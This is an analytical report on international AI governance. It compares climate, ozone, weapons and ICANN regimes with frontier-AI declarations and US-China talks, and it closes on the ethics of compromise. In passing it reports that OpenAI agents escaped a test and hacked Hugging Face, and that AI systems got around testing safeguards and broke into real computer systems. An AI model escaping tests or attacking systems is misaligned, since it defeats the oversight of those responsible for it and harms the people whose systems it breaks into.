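Governments also deal with some issues through overlapping authorities. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) use the term "regime complex" for a loosely linked set of institutions that deal with one issue, with none in charge of the others. A regime complex falls between a single treaty with one set of rules and separate bodies with little or no connection. In 2010 the climate complex included the UN climate convention, the G20, the World Bank, technology deals with China, and California's emissions law.

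States build a comprehensive regime when nearly all the most powerful ones want similar things. Otherwise, states that agree with each other form clubs. Keohane and Victor argue that a regime complex can be better than any single treaty that states would realistically sign, because groups of countries can move at different speeds and try different rules. A single treaty is a monopoly, and its mistakes are hard to fix. Kazakhstan, for instance, tried for more than a decade to join the group of countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol so that it could trade in carbon markets, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

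They judge a regime complex by whether its parts reinforce each other, answer to the people affected, produce net benefits, have clear rules, can last, and keep up with the science. The Kyoto-era system did badly on all six. They concede that an ideal comprehensive treaty would be better than a regime complex, if states would agree to one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in fridges and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Community originally signed it, and every country has since joined. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat says members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

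Trade measures made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them, so each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Developing countries also got more time to switch and a fund that covers their extra costs of switching. According to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023), the fund has helped 144 countries, and its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts total payments at $3.9 billion by 2025. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, although nearly half of that is unspent money from earlier funding.

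WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, but Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that space debris and emissions from feedstocks (ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products) could delay recovery by up to a decade.

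Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is fairly easy to detect, because the chemicals end up in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, years after every country had agreed to stop making it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But detection doesn't always lead to action. Scientists still observe more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reports account for. In November the members responded by encouraging voluntary data sharing and asking for more analysis.

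A club of chip-producing countries could imitate the ozone treaty's trade measures by refusing to sell chips to outsiders, and its fund by sharing computing power with members. But anyone can copy a model across a border in minutes, and atmospheric measurements can't detect this as they can detect CFC emissions. A list of dangerous AI capabilities could also be out of date within months, whereas the ozone treaty didn't need constant rewriting because chemicals such as CFC-11 don't change.

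Keohane and Victor attribute the treaty's success mainly to the arrival of very cheap substitutes. AI developers can't yet replace a powerful model with one that is equally useful and reliably safe. Chemical companies knew a lot about substitutes, but government and university scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer themselves. By contrast, AI companies hold much of the evidence about the dangers of their own products.

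### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but gave only the chemical ban an inspectorate.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Thousands, at military and industrial sites |
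| If a member suspects cheating | It can complain to the UN Security Council | It can demand an inspection at short notice |
| Destruction of stockpiles | No international check | Inspectors confirmed the destruction of over 72,000 tonnes, everything members had declared |

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site. Much of the truth emerged only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

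Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. The first argument has merit because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment.

The chemical inspectors have had failures too. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, gave up the stockpile it had declared, and used sarin again in 2017. But investigators identified the Syrian air force as responsible, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. The comparison between the conventions doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, because the Cold War had ended before the chemical ban took effect. It still suggests that inspectors make lying harder, and that a ban without them depends heavily on defectors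 to expose violations.

For inspectors, AI resembles biology more than chemistry. Destroying a chemical arsenal takes years and is hard to hide. Model weights fit on a few drives, so a developer could delete a dangerous model in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere. Large data centres would be easier to count, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were computing. Many of the people best able to do that work for the developers, and the methods inspectors learned one year might be obsolete the next. Chemical inspectors could draw on a mature industry whose processes change slowly.

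### ICANN

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a private non-profit organisation in California. It coordinates the internet's global address system, which directs anyone who types a web address to the right machine. It decides which endings exist, such as .com or .shop, and signs contracts with the companies that run them. A company that breaks its contract can lose the right to run its ending.

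The US government supervised ICANN from its founding in 1998 until 2016. Companies, engineers, user groups and civil society now help choose its directors and write its policies. Governments advise it through a committee, but the board can reject even their unanimous advice by a vote of 60 percent of directors. Under this arrangement ICANN has added more than 1,200 new domain endings, and arbitrators applying its rules have settled tens of thousands of disputes over domain names. No rival address system has attracted many users.

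ICANN has authority because a company that dropped out of the common address system would disappear from the internet for nearly everyone. Barrett considers this kind of common standard easy to sustain. ICANN does much less to restrain people who benefit from doing harm. When Ukraine asked it to take Russia's domains offline in 2022, it refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

AI companies could cooperate in a similar way on shared formats, such as labels for AI-generated images. But a downloaded model can run without a shared address system, so it will still work if its developer ignores a safety standard. ICANN also deals with open technical standards that engineers at universities and hundreds of companies understand, while AI developers keep many of their methods secret. Those methods also change much faster than the address system does.

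### From Kyoto to Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels, and none for developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. Keohane and Victor call the treaty's practical effect narrow, thin and symbolic. They cite studies concluding that the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty, did much more than Kyoto to limit warming gases.

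Kyoto also allowed rich countries to meet their targets partly by paying for cuts in poorer ones. Perhaps two-thirds or more of the resulting credits didn't represent real cuts. According to Ostrom, makers of refrigerants could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product, as from selling the refrigerant. Some appear to have made the gas mainly to get paid for destroying it. Checking was often poor. In a review of 93 projects, most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each. AI safety audits could have similar problems if governments suddenly required far more of them than competent auditors could carry out.

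The Paris Agreement of 2015 got nearly every country to join by letting each one decide what to promise. Members must submit a new plan every five years but face no penalty for missing a target. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. In 2015, the UN Environment Programme projected that the policies then in place would lead to between 3 and 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. By 2025, its projection under current policies had fallen to 2.8°C. That is real progress, but the agreement aims for well below 2°C, and emissions reached a record high in 2024. It's also hard to tell how much of the progress came from the agreement and how much from cheaper solar panels and batteries, which government policies helped bring about.

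Weak promises that countries gradually strengthen make some sense for the climate, which changes over decades, but AI changes much faster. ChatGPT didn't exist five years ago. Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, while a developer can keep a new model secret for months. And a country that breaks its climate promise adds only its own emissions, but a developer that releases a dangerous model gives it to anyone who wants a copy.

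### The case against having nobody in charge

When a company or government can choose among several authorities, it can go to the most lenient one. This is called forum shopping, and Keohane and Victor accept that it could lead to a race to the bottom. They propose that strict countries open their carbon markets only to countries with rules at least as strict. The European Union could similarly require safety tests, at least for AI developers that want to sell there.

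Critics also complain that many bodies write slightly different rules for the same thing. Ostrom found little such duplication among police departments, but she acknowledged that inconsistent policies can make new technology costly to develop. *Order out of Chaos* (2020) maps private rules for managing carbon and finds that public rules anchor them, so a system that looks chaotic has some order. AI would need widely accepted public rules to achieve similar order. Participants in a forum on AI cooperation agreed that fragmentation can cause problems without deliberate coordination, according to Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026).

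Capture by companies is a more serious worry. In 2019 ICANN removed the price caps on .org addresses, which many charities use, after receiving more than 3,000 public comments that were overwhelmingly against it. A year later its board blocked a private equity firm's bid of over $1.1 billion for the organisation that runs .org, but only after California's attorney general objected. The episode suggests both that companies can gain a lot of influence over a body they help to run and that an independent authority elsewhere can sometimes stop them. Keeping companies out altogether wouldn't solve the problem, because they also lobby governments, and regulators need information that only the companies have.

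Having many authorities also makes it easy for each to blame the others. After the Mexican break-in, Anthropic could point to unpatched government software, and Mexico could point to Claude's safeguards. A single responsible body isn't necessarily better. The Security Council is clearly responsible for complaints about biological weapons, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. Giving each authority a specific duty and letting someone else penalise it for failing would help more.

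Slowness is mostly a problem for bodies that need everyone's consent. The UN climate convention went for years without formal voting procedures because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused. ICANN is also slow. It took applications for new domain name endings in 2012 and scheduled the next round for 2026. Independent authorities can act sooner because they don't have to wait for each other, but nobody else has to follow them. The US government, for example, did not wait for others when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

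### Does the model fit AI?

Some scholars think polycentric governance suits AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies Ostrom's work to AI rules and argues that a networked system may cope with rapid change better than a hierarchy. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, sees such a system already emerging, as international forums agree on using AI to solve shared problems without demanding identical regulations. This view is probably right about useful applications, where countries gain by cooperating, but such cooperation doesn't show that they would hold back from something dangerous but profitable.

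*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's work to the resources that go into AI. Its examples include EuroHPC, a European initiative that pools publicly funded computing power for broad access, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. Both could make AI less concentrated, but if more people can build powerful models, more people may have to be careful with them.

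*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts the model for commercial AI but rejects it for strategic programmes aimed at artificial general intelligence. Commercial AI already has overlapping standards bodies, laws and company ethics boards. Rival strategic programmes, it argues, lack the shared norms, openness and verification that a regime needs, and their staff don't meet often enough to build trust. These requirements are close to the conditions on Ostrom's list. But a single AI system can belong to both categories. Fable 5 was a commercial product when the US government restricted it on security grounds.

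Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, are more pessimistic. They argue that the United States sees no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights. They think better summits won't change either position, and they expect rapid progress only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety.

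Wilkinson and colleagues find that crisis responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, and they describe the global response to COVID-19 as disjointed. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up direct lines of communication between rival governments. Loose networks of authorities could do much of this now, without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty.

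## What have governments and companies agreed about frontier AI?

By December 2026, many governments and companies had agreed that developers should test frontier models, share the results and warn others when something goes wrong. Their promises are mostly voluntary, and none of the agreements in the table below has a penalty for breaking it. Some agreements stayed open for new signatures, so the signatory counts apply only to the dates given.

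| Text | Date | Who agreed | Notable absentees | Main content | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | Study the risks together | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at the summit | DeepSeek | Set risk thresholds, and drop any model that can't stay below them | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | None, but the US later voted against the panel's membership | Scientific reports and regular discussions | None |
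| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, France, UK, Japan | Test models, share incident reports, explore a new institution | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25 September 2026 | US and China | Everyone else | Discuss risks and report serious incidents | None |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies on the list of 10 November | US, China, Google, Meta | Common tests, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | None of its own |
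| US–China understanding on military AI | 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to the US Treasury secretary | Everyone else | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | None announced |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | 23 November 2026 | Issued by the summit | Doesn't apply | Invest in AI capacity in poorer countries | None |

### The Seoul commitments

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish a plan for staying below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

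That last promise is probably the closest AI developers have come to accepting a red line together. Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu all made it. But each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether its model has crossed them, and can move them later. In the two-developer race, a developer that broke the Seoul commitments would face only some embarrassment, so they would do little to reduce the gain from going fast.

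Governments at Seoul also agreed to connect their national AI institutes. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU but not China, launched a network to develop common ways of testing models. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It can make test results easier to compare, but neither the network nor its members can block a model's release.

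### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued the Call for Control just before world leaders spoke at the UN General Assembly. The version in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names on it, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The leaders point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. They make three requests:

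- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

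Only a government can make testing mandatory, but the leaders address their first request to companies and never ask governments to pass the necessary laws.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious idea in the text, but the leaders ask states only to "explore" it. Under the Call for Control, crossing a threshold would only lead states to hold a meeting, whereas under the Seoul commitments a company has to abandon a model if it can't bring the model's risks back below its threshold. A meeting could still be valuable, because governments that already have a forum and some technical staff would lose less time in a crisis.

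The United States and China did not join. France, which was about to lead two initiatives of its own, also did not join at first, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, seven weeks after the Call for Control, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting led to the Paris Call. Five of its first six countries had already supported the Call for Control, so the main new supporters were companies.

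The reported number of signatories varies by date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. On 10 November, Government.nl listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica (2026). The 18 may represent fewer countries, since two leaders can come from the same country, as they did from Finland for the Call for Control.

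The first of the signatories' three commitments is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository that could hold tests and risk assessments. This would make it easier to compare evaluations, such as the two evaluations of Moonshot's models.

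In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Including internal use is sensible, because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test. But the shutdown promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it can't cover a model that someone has downloaded. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

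The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that gives evaluators little access today could plausibly claim to be keeping this promise without giving them more. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

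Under the third commitment, signatories will share information about serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way. They will also explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Governments promise confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without retaliation. These channels may be one of the more useful parts of the declaration, because employees may report incidents that their company would rather hide.

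The published versions differ on which areas need urgent results. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add verification. None of the three commitments mentions verification by name, although independent evaluators would do some of that work.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

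The French safety group CeSIA has criticised the Paris Call, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Both criticisms are correct. The declaration has no inspectors, deadlines or penalties, and it names no level of risk that a model must not exceed. It requires developers to be able to shut a model down but does not specify when they must do so. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of two years earlier, which at least require each company to set its own limit.

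Macron presents the declaration as a success because everyone made commitments on evaluation, incident warnings and developers' responsibility. The declaration's stated aim is to lay "the necessary foundations" for safe adoption. This defence is reasonable, though incomplete. A shared risk limit would be hard to apply before governments and companies agree how to measure the risk, and a stricter text might have attracted fewer companies.

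In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to the declaration's principles to get access to markets. If the European Union required this, a developer that refused would lose many customers, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trading partners. But the principles are so flexible that agreeing to them would require little of a company. Market access would have to depend on something an outsider could check, such as whether a company had let qualified evaluators test its model before release.

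The missing signatories are at least as serious a problem as the weak wording. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google's absence leaves out one of the three leading American developers, and because no Chinese company signed, the framework doesn't cover the open-weight models that hackers can use when American companies turn them away. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 would be a better test of whether the Paris approach can spread, because it includes both the United States and China.

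### The United Nations

The number of leaders who raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 23 September, the Security Council held a meeting, organised by France, on the malicious use of AI and the loss of control over advanced models. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the scheduled speakers and noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited. According to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity.

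Executives rarely ask for rules on their own products. They may sincerely want protection from a race that none of them can leave on their own, they may expect to cope with regulation better than smaller competitors would, or both. The UN Security Council can bind states only through a resolution, which the United States or China can veto. The meeting's main effect was probably to make AI safety a normal subject for the Council.

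The General Assembly created two permanent bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who summarise evidence but don't prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September, exactly two months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped, the panel published a brief on the incident. According to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Two months is fast for an international scientific body, but slow compared with how quickly developers release new models.

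A second brief, in November, was about helping more countries test AI. Models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that passes its safety tests in English may therefore be dangerous for people who speak another language, so their countries have a reason to run their own tests.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. The Dialogue gives these countries a place to object to risks that other countries create, but participants can't use it to impose rules on anyone.

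### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reported that more than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended. Finland's transport and communications minister said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

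Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to persuade them to do so.

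The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and manage AI. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Such pools would do little to prevent a disaster at a frontier laboratory, but donors could offer them to poorer countries in return for joining a stricter agreement.

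Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further than the Call to Action. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted governments to buy a company's models only if they came with a "kill switch" that cuts off access in an emergency. The switch would help if a hospital or ministry relied on a model that malfunctioned. It wouldn't stop the bank hack, because an agent can attack Barbados from a server in a country that keeps the model running. Liability would cover that case better, provided a court could make the foreign company pay.

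### The American position

At the UN on 22 September, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that the United States would have no part in. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and doesn't want to stifle its growth. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he added that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and lead in it "safely and responsibly".

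This is an argument for national control as well as for growth. Trump has written that the administration already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and the order that took Fable 5 offline in June supports his claim. From the administration's point of view, an international institution would add little to that power and would give other countries a say in how the United States uses it. Bessent also argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

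Trump's case against the warnings is less convincing. In his UN speech, he compared people who fear AI to people who had supposedly predicted that climate change would kill everyone within 12 years. The 2018 UN climate report he had in mind made no such prediction. It warned about the effects of passing 1.5°C of warming. Some of the people warning about AI run the companies that would lose most from a slowdown. Ten days before the speech, Amodei had asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of these companies, called the fears overblown.

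American officials cooperate more than the speech suggests. They tested Kimi K3 with the British, joined the discussions in Paris, and agreed to an incident channel with China. But the administration refuses anything that would let foreigners restrict American development.

### The Chinese position

China's leaders talk more readily about safety than Trump does. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Benton, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). China also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and objects to smaller groups of countries taking that role.

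In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. The offer addresses the main complaint at Bridgetown, that a few countries and companies keep the technology to themselves. The organization would also give China considerable influence over the rules, and perhaps new customers for its open-weight models.

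China supports human control of AI but hasn't joined initiatives that might let outsiders check for it. It stayed out of the Call for Control, whose proposed institution would "enable verification", and the Paris Call, which includes independent evaluators. China may dislike initiatives that Western governments wrote without it. But if Wilkinson and colleagues are right that it can't accept outside access to confidential model weights, it would object to a UN body with inspectors as well as a Western one.

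### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi have been the most important hold-outs from the multilateral texts, but they have negotiated with each other. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's state news agency kept using "artificial intelligence".

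On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This could do more for safety than most of the declarations, because Chinese laboratories have published few safety evaluations. The incident channel is promising too, but its design is vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Someone also has to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, it is unclear whether the White House would tell Beijing before it knew how much damage the model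 had done.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Letting a drone choose a single truck to destroy would break the first rule but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who studies the evidence or one who approves a hundred targets in an hour. An earlier US–China statement, on nuclear weapons, covers a much narrower decision.

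Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that the rivalry wouldn't affect the agreement on military AI. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

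### Does any of this bind anyone?

None of the declarations is legally binding, though a company that ignores the Paris Call might displease its employees and the French president. The Paris signatories do commit themselves to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment adds nothing where the standards are already law or where no authority has set any.

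Binding rules on frontier models come mainly from domestic and EU law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. This covers much of what the Paris Call asks for, but only for companies that do business in the EU. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but on prohibitions it requires them only to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

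Outright prohibitions are rarer still. The AI Act has several, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but they apply to particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, and not to building a model that is too dangerous to control. The Call for Control, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown Call to Action contain no prohibitions, although the campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments for some. That leaves the Seoul promise to abandon models with intolerable risks, in which each company defines "intolerable" for itself, and the understanding between Trump and Xi, in which "major" has no public definition.

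## When is it wrong to compromise?

The Paris Call leaves out any shared limit on risk, and a stricter text might have attracted fewer signatures. Political philosophers have long debated whether such a compromise is sensible or shameful, mostly by studying treaties, constitutions and wars.

### Compromise as a virtue

People who disagree about justice still have to live under the same tax system. Gutmann and Thompson (2013) argue in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* that politicians waste time looking for common ground, since there is seldom enough of it to settle anything important. They recommend the "classic compromise", in which every side gains on balance but gives up something valuable because its opponents insist.

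Their model is the American tax reform of 1986, which Gutmann and Thompson (2010) describe in an earlier article. Democrats wanted to close loopholes and accepted a cut in the top tax rate from 50 to 28 percent. Republicans wanted lower rates and accepted the loss of $30 billion a year in deductions. The new law didn't fit either side's principles, but both preferred it to the old one.

Refusing to compromise favours the status quo, which can get worse even if nobody wants it to. If Congress had refused to raise the debt ceiling in 2011, the economy would have got worse. So Gutmann and Thompson would ask whether a deal, or any feasible alternative to it, improves on what will happen without one.

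Some theorists value compromise for more than its usefulness. Christian Rostbøll argues in *Democratic Respect and Compromise* that a majority shows respect for the minority when it makes concessions it could have avoided, and that this can make the resulting policy more legitimate. Simon May disagrees, arguing that people have only strategic reasons to compromise on moral questions. On this view, they still think they are right and give way to avoid something worse. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* is one of several replies to May. May's critics often argue that when someone equally thoughtful and well informed disagrees with you, you have some reason to doubt yourself.

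Even people who favor compromise attach conditions to it. The Blog of the APA's *Must We Compromise* (2025) points out that well-connected people get better deals, so habitual compromise can reinforce inequality. Equality may be a reason to make concessions to weaker parties but not to stronger ones. Even a justified compromise can wrong someone. According to *Political compromise and dirty hands*, representatives have to deal fairly with opponents while staying loyal to the people who elected them, and they can't fully do both.

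### Margalit's rotten compromises

The best-known attempt to rule out particular deals comes from the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, whose 2005 lectures became the book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order in which systematic cruelty and humiliation are permanent. He defines cruelty as a pattern of deliberately causing pain and distress, and humiliation as treating people as though they weren't human.

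Margalit singles out these two evils because he thinks morality concerns how we should treat people simply for being human. A regime that denies some people's humanity therefore attacks the basis of morality, as well as breaking particular moral rules.

The prohibition is strict but narrow. Margalit would let people give up a great deal of justice for a lasting peace, and illustrates this with an invented country, Under-Dog, that has lost two provinces to an aggressor. In one, called Bread, a harsh military government oppresses a large population. The other, Butter, is nearly empty but contains a national shrine and probably natural gas. The aggressor offers to return one province if Under-Dog permanently gives up its claim to the other. Margalit calls taking Bread a shabby compromise. It is unjust, since both provinces belong to Under-Dog, but Under-Dog may accept it and must then keep its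 word. Taking Butter would be a rotten compromise, because Under-Dog would be leaving its own people to cruelty and humiliation.

Real cases are harder. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a mostly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks the agreement was rotten because it was signed with Hitler, who rejected the idea of a shared humanity altogether, and not because of its terms. If a respectable German democrat had asked for the same land on behalf of the people living there, he thinks, that would have been a moral argument, though perhaps a flawed one.

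Margalit considers Britain's wartime alliance with Stalin acceptable, even though Stalin had killed far more people than Hitler by the time it began. He rejects the Yalta agreement of 1945 because it accepted Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe. The agreement also led British and American forces to return over two million displaced people, many of them former prisoners of war, to the Soviet Union whether or not they wanted to go.

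The US Constitution is the most interesting case because admirable people wrote it. To get the southern states to join, the framers prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required free states to hand back people who had escaped slavery. If the framers believed that a union would end slavery sooner, Margalit says this would excuse the compromise only if the people suffering at the time could expect to benefit within about a generation. He calls this the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the promised land. People may choose to sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody else may force them to.

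In the lectures, Margalit thought the union had probably done more to undermine slavery than to help it, and that the 20-year clause pushed the test to its limit. Margalit (2009) was blunter in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about the book, and called slavery "a cockroach in the soup", which spoils the whole bowl, rather than a fly in the ointment. The blunter verdict seems right by Margalit's own standard, because the 1808 clause promised only an end to imports, and slavery lasted until 1865.

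Margalit often says that one must avoid rotten compromises "come what may", but he admits that this is an overstatement. He holds that one may accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. In 1944 Adolf Eichmann offered to spare a million Hungarian Jews in exchange for ten thousand trucks. Margalit writes that accepting would not have been a rotten compromise.

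### What the critics say

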